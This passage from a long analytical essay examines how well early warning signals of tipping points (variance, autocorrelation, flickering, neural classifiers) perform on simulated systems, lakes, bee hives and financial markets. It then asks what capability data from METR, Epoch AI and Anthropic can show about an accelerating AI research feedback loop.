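Masuda addresses this by testing the shape of the rise. Close to a fold, the variance grows in proportion to 1/√(distance to the fold), so it rises slowly at first and then more and more steeply. His method repeatedly fits a curve of this general type and a straight line to the variances measured so far. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better than the line three times in a row. The estimated tipping point is where the fitted curve becomes infinite.

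The method detected the approaching change in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the system, and gave no false alarms in 200 runs where no change was coming. But it compares the curve only with a straight line, so shocks that grow at an accelerating pace might still lead to wrong results.

The method was much less reliable about where the change would come. In one system with a true threshold of 3.08, the estimates averaged 3.01, but 30 per cent of them missed by more than a tenth of the range the condition had to cover. When the shocks were persistent and the readings unevenly spaced, 68 per cent missed by that much. The earliest alarms also tended to put the threshold too close. Masuda used up to 50 levels of the outside condition with 100 readings at each, for a total of up to 5,000 readings, which would take more than 400 years to collect at one a month.

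Spatial signals need far less time because they compare many parts of a system at one moment, such as patches of vegetation or, in an economy, firms or regions. If every part is losing stability, their fluctuations should grow and they should differ more from each other. But the parts also differ for lasting reasons. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows that the expected variance between parts is the sum of the variance from these lasting differences and the variance from fluctuations. If the first falls from 4 to 2 while the second grows from 0.1 to 1, the total falls from 4.1 to 3, so the system appears more stable even though the variance from fluctuations has grown tenfold.

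In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) simulated networks whose links gradually weakened until some parts of the network collapsed. Weaker links made the parts more alike, so the ordinary spatial variance fell as the tipping point approached instead of rising. Subtracting each part's own earlier level largely solved this problem. In eight of ten kinds of simulation, the corrected variance rose with a detectable steepening in at least 85 per cent of the 40 networks tested. This correction requires readings from a time when the system was still far from its tipping point.

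When shocks are large, a system may flicker, or jump back and forth between its two states before it settles in the new one. Like slowing down, flickering raises the variance, but it also gives direct evidence that a second state exists. In the worked equation, flickering is easiest to observe around p = 0, where the unstable state is 1 unit from both stable states. At p = 0.3 it is 0.45 from the low state but 1.46 from the high one, so a system that jumps up will rarely come back. An analyst who starts watching late may therefore see one jump and no flickering.

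Other researchers let a neural network find the warning patterns. They simulate many systems and train the network to distinguish those that tip from those that don't. Bury and others introduced such a classifier in 2021. Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, extended the approach to systems that change in separate steps, such as animal populations with one breeding season a year. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, trained their network to recognise whether an approaching transition would be abrupt or smooth, which variance and autocorrelation alone do not show. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, aimed to predict when tipping would occur, including from irregularly timed readings.

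These classifiers can combine many faint patterns without anyone choosing the statistics in advance, but they depend heavily on how closely the training simulations resemble the real system. Simulated shocks usually follow a simple random process, whereas a real economic series may contain changes in accounting, seasonal orders and revisions. A classifier not trained on these could misclassify them as a loss of stability.

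### Jumps without a warning

All these signals assume that the system loses stability gradually and that this loss is visible in the data. Fang and colleagues point out that the theory behind critical slowing down does not apply when a large shock or a rapid change causes the jump. In the worked example, a single shock of more than 1 unit would tip the system at p = 0, even though the recovery rate there is still 2.

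Whether a change in speed gives warning depends on how suddenly it happens. Because v, the speed at which the stable states move, takes the place of p in the worked equation, a slow increase in v produces the usual slowing down. If v suddenly goes from 0 to 0.4, just past the critical speed, the whole jump takes about 20 time units, too few to fill one 50-reading window.

In systems with many variables, the signal can be hidden even when the jump comes from an ordinary fold, because analysts seldom measure exactly the quantity that is losing stability. Suppose the available series is the sum of x and an unrelated, stable fluctuation whose variance is nine times that of x at p = 0. By p = 0.3 the variance of x has more than doubled, but the variance of the series has risen by only 13 per cent, well within the error of most estimates. The variance of the series has almost doubled by p = 0.38,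 but hardly any time is left by then. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that an analyst who mistakes such a mixture for x itself will also overestimate how far away the tipping point is, and they conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety.

Measuring the recovery rate directly does not avoid this, because the slowest part of the system limits how fast the whole recovers. If x interacts with a second variable that always recovers at a rate of 0.5, the slowest rate in the system stays close to 0.5 until p reaches about 0.35, where x becomes the slower of the two. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a similar case, and the measured rate showed little trend until shortly before the jump.

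A similar problem arises when one system tips another. Ashwin and colleagues modelled a slow upstream system that pushes a downstream system, which changes about 20 times as fast. In one version, the push occurs only while the upstream system is jumping, much as an ice sheet releases most of its meltwater while it collapses. They varied the strength of the push at random, so some downstream systems tipped and others did not.

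Before the upstream jump, nothing was making the downstream system less stable, and its fluctuations did not indicate how strong the push would be. Predictions of whether it would tip were no better than guessing. In another version, where the two systems were always linked, these predictions were better than guessing but still worse than those for the upstream system. A forecaster who watches only the downstream system could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still get no warning until the upstream jump is under way.

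### Warnings without a jump

Early warning signals measure how stable a system is now, but a forecast also depends on where outside conditions are heading. Ashwin and colleagues ran their simple system with a condition that rose almost to the fold and then turned back. The recovery rate fell as the condition rose, correctly indicating a growing risk, but extending that trend predicted a jump that never came. The forecast was wrong because it assumed that the condition would keep rising.

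Recovery also slows before some changes that involve no jump. One of Masuda's test systems is a population that would settle at 10 units without harvesting. When a share u of it is harvested per time unit, it settles at 10(1 − u) and recovers at a rate of 1 − u. As u approaches 1, recovery slows to a halt and the variance grows without limit, as they do near a fold. But the population shrinks smoothly to zero, with no second stable state along the way. The variance-only method still raised an alarm in 96 of 100 runs.

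Feedback loops whose gain stays below 1 behave similarly. If each turn of a loop passes on a share g of a disturbance, and a new random shock arrives every turn, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − g²). Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance. A loop between job losses and demand, for example, could produce stronger and longer swings as its gain rose, whether or not the economy had a second stable state.

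Researchers have often tested these signals on historical cases, such as lakes that turned murky or abrupt changes in the ancient climate. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found that choosing cases because they tipped makes the signals look more reliable than they are. They simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a fold, but 266 collapsed by chance.

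Boettiger and Hastings examined the readings from before each collapse. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common among these 266 populations than among all the simulated ones. To collapse by chance, a population has to decline several times in a row without recovering. These declines make successive readings more alike and move them far from the average, which raises autocorrelation and variance towards the end of the series.

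Such cases should not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because a population in the same position at the time of the warning would probably have recovered, as most did. Fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold worked better and found no sign of a fold in any of the 266 cases, although Boettiger and Hastings caution that this approach may also be subject to the bias.

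The fallacy in their title is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. In a 1968 case, the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested on this mistake. An expert had calculated that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the culprit's description, but in a large population several innocent people might match it.

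Studying only systems that tipped can make a good warning signal seem far more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems are approaching a fold, and a signal appears in 9 of those 10 but also in 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 108 systems that show the signal, only 9, or about 8 per cent, are approaching a fold. A study of only those 10 systems, after they tipped, would show a 90 per cent success rate and miss the 99 false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments that start many copies of the same system and keep the results from every copy, including those that never tip.

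## How the warning signs have performed on real data

Researchers have mostly tested early warning signals on systems that later tipped. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* (Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong, 2018) lists 32 papers from 2014 to 2017, some of them on simulated data. Most of these papers reported finding signals. Tests that also include systems that stayed stable have given much weaker results.

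### Lakes

Shallow lakes should suit the method well, because ecologists understand why they can be either clear or murky. In 2012 Wang and others used sediment layers to reconstruct the history of a lake that had turned murky. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) reports that the lake flickered between clear and murky for years before the final change. But the researchers already knew that this lake had tipped, and we can't tell from one lake how many others flicker and then stay clear.

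In an experiment, Carpenter and others gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until the lake underwent a regime shift. Variance and autocorrelation in the water quality and plankton data rose as the shift approached, as the theory predicts. Unlike these researchers, people who manage lakes often don't know what is pushing a lake or in which direction.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran a broader test with plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first checked which lakes had undergone the kind of jump the theory describes. To qualify, the amount of plankton in a lake had to change abruptly both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients, cluster around two levels, and show some sign of hysteresis.

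Of the 18 cases (algae and tiny animals in each of the nine lakes), only four met these criteria. In Lake Washington, the algae met them but the animals did not, although both had changed abruptly. In Lake Mendota, where earlier researchers had identified a regime shift, neither group met them. Ecologists may therefore have tested the signals on some cases that never involved a fold.

O'Brien and colleagues then compared 44 series that preceded such a jump with 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whichever way detected the most jumps, so that the signals would perform as well as possible. The methods they tested included EWSNet, the neural network that Deb and others had trained on simulations. The best single indicator combined several plankton series from the same lake.

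| Method | Readings | Alarm before a jump | Alarm with no jump ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Best single indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% |
| EWSNet, trained on unscaled data | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, trained on unscaled data | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, trained on scaled data | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, trained on scaled data | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

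A useful test raises many more alarms before a jump than at other times. EWSNet raised an alarm for nearly every lake or for hardly any, depending on how its developers had scaled the training data. Testing it on only the 44 series that preceded a jump would have given a success rate of about 90 per cent.

The usual procedure, which moves a window along a single series, correctly classified only 29 per cent of the yearly series. The most successful approach, which combined several series in a window that grew as new readings arrived, correctly classified 71 per cent, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be below 50 per cent.

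These results may understate how well the theory works. O'Brien and colleagues call their sorting of the lakes a best guess, and some kinds of plankton may reveal little about the lake as a whole. An analyst could choose more informative kinds with a detailed model of the lake, but few lake managers have one.

### Honey bee colonies

Bees keep their hive near 35 °C in summer, so changes in the hive's temperature might reveal that a colony is weakening. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested this with readings taken every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy between August and November 2018. Beekeepers treated five of the colonies against a parasitic mite and left the other five infested. Four of the infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. The researchers calculated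 each indicator for a given date using only the readings available by then, as a beekeeper would have to.

Each indicator's score measures how well it separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A perfect indicator scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
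| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was the average temperature itself, which is not a measure of critical slowing down. It would still have been a poor alarm, because all the hives cooled in autumn, whether or not the colony was dying. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced correct detections against false alarms and required the signal to last at least five days. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived.

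Temperature was also a poor guide to colony size. In several hives it stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell. But better measurements might not have been enough. When the researchers simulated a colony whose size they knew exactly, one year of data gave no lasting signal, no matter how often they sampled it. A reliable signal took about 1,600 days of data, but infested colonies can collapse within one or two years.

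Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and one hive behaving differently could have changed them considerably. The infested and treated hives also stood 4 km apart, so local conditions may have affected the comparison. But the method gave false alarms in all six surviving colonies, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it now.

### Financial markets

Stock markets have much longer and more detailed records than lakes or hives. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues studied daily prices before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They used only data up to the Dow Jones index's peak, which came at least a month before each crash. The variance of prices around their trend rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. They found the same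 general pattern in four other US and European indices, though the evidence was weaker for some crashes.

If the markets had been approaching a fold, autocorrelation should have risen too, but it did not. Guttal and colleagues therefore suggest that increasingly strong shocks hit the markets until one tipped them, without the markets first becoming less stable. This would explain the data, but so would a market with only one stable state that becomes more turbulent before a crash.

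Equally strong rises in variance occurred 16 times in 115 years of Dow Jones data. Nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms. All eight crises in the study had at least one signal beforehand.

That is a much better record than in the lakes, but the count is generous. Based on the listed dates, the alarm was on for about 22 of the 115 years. The count includes a signal that ended in May 1927 as a warning of the October 1929 crash. The warning of the 2000 crash began in December 1995, so an investor who sold at once would have missed most of the boom. Some of the eight crises were fairly minor, and only five of the 16 signals came before the four major crashes. The choice of statistic also matters. Volatility, which measures how much daily returns vary, did not rise consistently before the 2000 crash in either the Dow Jones or the S&P 500.

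*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) tested for slowing down before the 1987 crash, the Asian crisis of 1997 and the crashes of 2000 and 2008. It found evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash, but mixed or insignificant results for the other three. Guttal and colleagues, however, found no slowing down before the 1987 crash in any of the three US indices. If the result for a single well-documented crash depends on the method, an analyst watching a live market has little reason to trust either result.

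Wen and colleagues tested the warning signs on more than 38 million trades of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen between 1995 and 2010, rather than on a few famous crashes. They counted a move as large if it was in the top 5 per cent. Large moves were 1.7 to 12 times as likely after a recent signal as without one, depending on the indicator and the period. In most of the tests, a large move soon followed more than a tenth of signals.

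This is some of the best evidence that the signals contain information, because the test counts false alarms as well as hits. But Wen and colleagues chose the window lengths and other settings that worked best on the same data, so the signals would probably do worse on new data. Turbulent periods also tend to cluster in currency markets, so an indicator that detects turbulence will often be followed by more of it, whether or not the market has a tipping point.

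Research on cryptocurrencies shows how easily a list of successful warnings can mislead. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (2020) pairs each sharp rise in price variability with the price collapse that followed it. But cryptocurrency prices collapse so often that many randomly chosen dates could also be paired with a later collapse.

### Signals that are hard to score

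Researchers have also found warning signs in systems that have not yet tipped. Fang and colleagues describe a study of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Variance and autocorrelation both rose in temperature and salinity data from 1900 to 2020, which suggests that the currents are losing stability and may be approaching a tipping point. Nobody can tell whether this warning is correct or a false alarm until the currents collapse or recover.

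Boulton, Buxton and Lenton looked for a tipping point that many people would welcome, the shift from petrol to electric cars. They measured the share of advert views on a British second-hand car website that went to electric cars between 2018 and 2023. This share jumped when petrol was scarce or expensive. They also reported that its variance and autocorrelation were rising, which could mean that the dominance of petrol cars was becoming less stable.

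Advert views measure interest, though, and many people look at cars they never buy. Even a rapid rise in sales would not confirm the warning, because sales also rise rapidly on the steep part of an ordinary S-curve. The evidence would be stronger if a temporary rise in petrol prices pushed up electric car sales, and sales stayed high after petrol prices fell back. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as cheaper batteries.

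### How rare shifts weaken an alarm

If shifts are rare, even a good test gives mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of 1,000 systems. For other cases, Bayes' theorem, which Proverbio and colleagues apply to warning signals, gives

share of alarms that are true = hb/[hb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the share of periods that precede a shift, h is the share of those periods in which the test raises an alarm, and f is the share of all other periods in which it raises one.

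Suppose 5 per cent of periods precede a shift, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but also raises an alarm in 20 per cent of the rest. Over 1,000 periods it would raise 40 true alarms and 190 false ones, so about 17 per cent of its alarms would be true.

An alarm still raises the chance of a shift from 5 to 17 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3 per cent. This hypothetical test is much better than any that O'Brien and colleagues found for lakes. The next table applies the same 5 per cent starting chance to their results for yearly data.

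| Test | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Best single lake indicator | 70% | 48% | 7% |
| EWSNet, trained on unscaled data | 88% | 94% | 5% |
| EWSNet, trained on scaled data | 8% | 3% | 12% |

The hypothetical test would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20 to about 4 per cent for half of its alarms to be true. Another approach is to wait until two signals agree. If two tests with the original 20 per cent rate made their errors independently, about 46 per cent of their joint alarms would be true. But variance and autocorrelation are usually calculated from the same readings, so they are often wrong at the same time, and the real gain would be smaller.

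### When a signal has been useful

Signals have worked best where researchers already had good reason to expect a tipping point. Before ecologists looked for flickering, they had explained how a shallow lake can have two stable states, and Carpenter's team knew what was pushing their lake towards a shift. Without such knowledge, a signal could have many other causes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never undergo an abrupt transition.

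The readings also have to be frequent enough for the system. Wen and colleagues repeated their currency analysis with fewer and fewer readings. Most of the signals they had found at intervals of 15 or 30 seconds became unreliable once the readings were more than about two minutes apart. The largest crash in their data lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so hourly prices would have missed it almost entirely.

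It also helps to compare a system with similar ones that are not under the same pressure. Data from the treated hives showed that the apparent warnings in the infested ones were mostly due to autumn. An analyst studying a single economy or technology has no such comparison and has to rely on its earlier history, when other conditions may have been different.

Warning signals may be more useful for measuring present stability than for forecasting. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using them this way for lakes, since a manager may want to know that an ecosystem is recovering more slowly even if it has no second state to jump to. They would still need to be tested against direct observations of how the lake recovers from disturbances.

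An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if the response costs little compared with the damage it might prevent. If 17 per cent of alarms are true and a response always prevents the damage, acting on every alarm is worthwhile as long as each response costs less than 17 per cent of the damage from a shift. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an imperfect warning a month early could help a beekeeper. O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in EWSNet where missing a shift would do more harm than intervening needlessly. But the version that caught about 90 per cent of jumps also raised an alarm for most stable lakes, so a manager who followed it would intervene almost everywhere, which they could do without a test.

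## What the data on AI progress can show about a coming shift

Researchers who track AI progress have only a few years of test scores, and the tests keep changing. Even so, they have found several dates after which progress was faster.

METR measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. The two periods overlap, so the 196-day estimate reflects some of the faster growth.

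The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise faster, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. A newer break in trend concerns only Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and published their findings that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is in the last row of this table.

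| Series | Date of the break | Pace afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon, as analysed by Epoch | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index | October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

### How analysts test for a break

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because the analyst can choose where to put the bend. A better fit alone therefore doesn't establish a break. Analysts can penalise the more flexible curve for each extra parameter, or fit each curve to part of the data and compare how well the curves predict the rest.

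Epoch AI compared predictions in this way for four measures of AI capability. For three of them (the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), it found strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onwards would predict. Two separate straight lines predicted these three best.

But two straight lines can also fit a curve that has no break. Suppose a score equals the square of the number of years since the start, so it goes 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, reaching 64 in year eight. The best-fitting straight line rises by 4 points a year over years zero to four and by 12 over years four to eight. An analyst might then look for whatever tripled the pace in year four, although nothing special happened that year. Extending the later line to year twelve gives 110 points, but the true score is 144.

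METR's doubling time is 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Either a gradually steepening curve or a single break would produce this sequence. Epoch AI acknowledges that its published method looks for one break, while real accelerations might be more continuous. The slower pace before April 2024 is also hard to estimate, because Epoch's scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

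### A faster total with no faster parts

Epoch AI notes that the break in its index roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

The overall record can bend even if both lines stay straight. Once the steeper line overtakes the other, the record follows it, much as the record for crossing the Atlantic passed from ships to planes. But reasoning models cannot explain a break five months before their release unless the estimated date of the break is off by about that much.

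AI companies' revenue shows the same effect. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 per cent and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated.

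A strengthening feedback loop could produce the same figures. To find the cause of a break, researchers have to look at what changed in each part.

### How tests create and hide jumps

Whether a progress curve bends also depends on the scale used to measure ability. The forum post *General capability* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. Stretching the upper part of such a scale would turn steady progress into accelerating progress. Evidence of two stable states would depend less on the scale, because smoothly stretching it cannot fill an empty gap between two clusters of scores.

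The same gain in ability changes an ordinary test score less near 0 or 100 per cent than in the middle. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year, multiplying its odds of answering a question correctly by 2.7 each time. Starting from 2 per cent, its scores over the next eight years would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. Progress would appear to speed up for four years and then slow down, even though the model improved steadily.

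Strict scoring makes the rise look even more sudden. In 2022 Jason Wei and others described "emergent abilities", which larger language models had but smaller ones lacked, and which extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from tests that gave no credit for partly correct answers. The next table shows the effect for a ten-step problem in which the model has to get every step right.

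| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A forecaster who measured single steps would have seen the improvement coming, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer. If useful AI research requires long chains of correct steps, steady progress on each step could quite suddenly strengthen the research loop.

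Changing the test can also change the trend. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 of its 33 models. The estimates for older models mostly fell, and those for newer ones rose.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doublings between the two | 4.0 | 5.9 |
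| Days per doubling | About 160 | About 110 |

On the new tasks, progress between the same models looked almost 50 per cent faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new set better overall. The doubling time for all models since 2023 changed less, from 165 days to 131, which is within the margin of error.

A test that is too easy cannot show acceleration, because a model that gets nearly everything right cannot score much higher. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years, so its index links many of them. METR increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

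METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 170 to 729. That interval spans just over two doublings, or about half a year of progress at the faster pace, so a single new model would have to be far ahead of the trend before anyone could be sure it was ahead. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

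METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. A break in the time-horizon trend may therefore overstate any change in what AI can do in a company.

### Why early warning signals fit these series badly

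Looking for critical slowing down is unlikely to solve these problems, because AI capability series lack most of what the method requires. This conclusion is an inference from how the signals work, not the result of a test on AI data.

AI capability has no stable level to return to, so an analyst would have to subtract the growth trend and study what remains. Any acceleration that this didn't remove would look like a warning sign.

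There are also too few readings to estimate the variance reliably. METR's January table has 14 models, 11 of which set a record when they came out. Even if 11 readings were independent, an estimate of their variance would typically be off by about 45 per cent. Revisions such as the 55 per cent rise in GPT-5's horizon could easily hide any real change in the fluctuations.

Another problem is that records cannot fall. If a company releases a disappointing model, the record stays where it was, so the series leaves out the setbacks an analyst would need to measure recovery.

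Finally, most models of AI research have no fold, only a threshold at which growth begins to accelerate. In these models, as the loop gain approaches 1, the effects of a temporary push, such as an early delivery of chips, last longer. In principle a laboratory could look for this in weekly data on its own research, but the public sees only a few finished AI models a year.

### Jump or change of pace at Anthropic

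Internal data made a large difference to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR scores for three newer, unreleased models, and including them raised the estimated pace of progress from 1.7 times the earlier rate, the figure Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but a jump alone no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included.

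AI progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper slope puts models further ahead of the old trend every year, whereas a jump happens only once.

The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.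 Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.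 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have given other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. A feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 would make progress settle at twice the pace that outside inputs alone would produce. To distinguish this from a gain above 1, METR would need to find that the pace kept rising even though staff and compute were not growing any faster. One change of slope over a single year cannot show that. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this finding because it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

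Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In August 2026 the company stated in the public version of its risk report that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the threshold.

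*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

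The data are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic chose 2 as a trigger for precautions, and nothing in the research loop changes at that value, so crossing it is not evidence of a tipping point.

### Measuring the loop itself

Laboratories also publish figures on how much AI helps their staff, and these are much higher than the change in the overall pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In informal polls in October, its employees estimated on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

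METR considers those polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample and question framing. The polls could still be accurate despite the slower overall pace, if the work that AI does not speed up holds back the rest.

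Estimating research output from the amount of code written requires further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, then applied standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. AI may write longer code for the same job, and much of the added code may be for projects that nobody would have paid a person to write.

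A more direct measure is whether AI makes good research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison comes closer to measuring the judgement that might hold the loop back, but it does not show how much these choices speed up research.

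To estimate the strength of the loop, outsiders need data that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could measure and publish.

| What outsiders need to know | What companies could provide | What was public by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast algorithms improve | Training compute for models released since 2024 | Estimates from about 3 to 10 times a year |
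| How research spending is divided | Separate totals for researchers, experiments and running AI systems | Partial figures for staff and experiments, almost nothing for running AI |
| How much a more capable model adds to research | A randomised trial of better models | Self-reported gains of 1.4 to 4 times |
| Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute | Trials that vary both, or a survey of managers | One inconclusive study |

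The survey of managers would be cheap to run. Managers would estimate how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If their answers were 10, 10 and 100 per cent, researchers and compute would each be limiting the gains from the other, so adding AI researchers without more chips would achieve little.

How companies divide their research spending could provide a rough check on the whole loop. The loop sustains acceleration only if one extra point of capability adds more than about 15 per cent to research effort. If companies spend efficiently, this effect equals the share of spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by the value of an extra point relative to running more copies of the same model. Cunningham and colleagues derive a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for that relative value from older studies. Even at 0.3, about half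 of all research spending would have to go on running AI, and at 0.15 all of it would not quite be enough.

This calculation suggests that the loop was still below the threshold, since that share of spending was probably small until coding agents spread. But the range comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models. The division of spending can also change quickly. OpenAI, for example, has increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding a hundredfold.

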